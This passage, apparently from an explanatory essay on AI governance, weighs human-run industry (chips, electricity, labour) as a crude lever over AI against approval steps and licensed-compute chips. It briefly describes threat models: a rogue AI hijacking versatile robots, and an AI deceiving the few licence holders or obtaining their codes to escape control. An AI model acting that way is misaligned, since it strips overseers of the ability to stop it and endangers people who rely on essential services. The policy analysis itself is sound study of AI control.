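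Restricting what each robot can do would come closer to preserving the need for people. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) want to steer manufacturers towards specialised robots and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities, to stop an enemy or a rogue AI from hijacking millions of versatile machines. If Lee is right that specialised robots leave part of the work to people, the policy would also preserve some of AI's dependence on people. But Vermeer and colleagues found few if any ways to restrict such combinations of abilities without risking economic competitiveness.

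*What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* goes further, proposing that each machine should learn at most one job, and only with the workers' consent. This would rule out versatile robots even for dangerous work. Regulators would also have to define what counts as a job. Even then, a thousand single-job machines might still run a factory together.

None of these proposals requires chip factories to employ people. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than most, because so few companies make advanced chips. But it would limit production wherever trained workers are scarce and raise chip prices for everyone, including hospitals. Cotra's map of the supply chain would cost much less. Mohseni also recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its abilities. Monitoring would show governments how much time they had left to use that dependence, though it would not preserve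 it.

### Compared with an approval step

AI depends on human-run industry for electricity and for chips to replace those that wear out. Nobody had to design this dependence, and ending it would take years of construction that outsiders could see. By contrast, a company that has a clerk approve payments could remove her approval button by changing a setting.

Dependence on human-run industry is a very crude way to control AI. A clerk who approves an AI system's payments can see each one and refuse it without blocking the rest, but electricians who cut the power to a data centre stop every program in it, including any that a hospital relies on. A strike by chip engineers would not stop any AI already running, since existing chips last for years. A quartz miner has no idea which AI system will use his quartz, so his work gives him no oversight. To use their leverage over AI in general, workers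 in many countries would have to agree that something was wrong and stop work together.

People would also have to manage without AI. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore essential services after a robot attack. A country in that position could hardly risk switching its robots off, even if the robots still needed people.

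*Keep the Future Human* proposes a more precise form of physical control. Chips would run only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission, so whoever issued the licences could stop a single model by refusing to renew its licence. This control would depend more on holding a cryptographic key than on supplying labour the AI needs. Only a few people would be needed to run it, so an AI that could deceive them or obtain their codes would not have to persuade anyone else.
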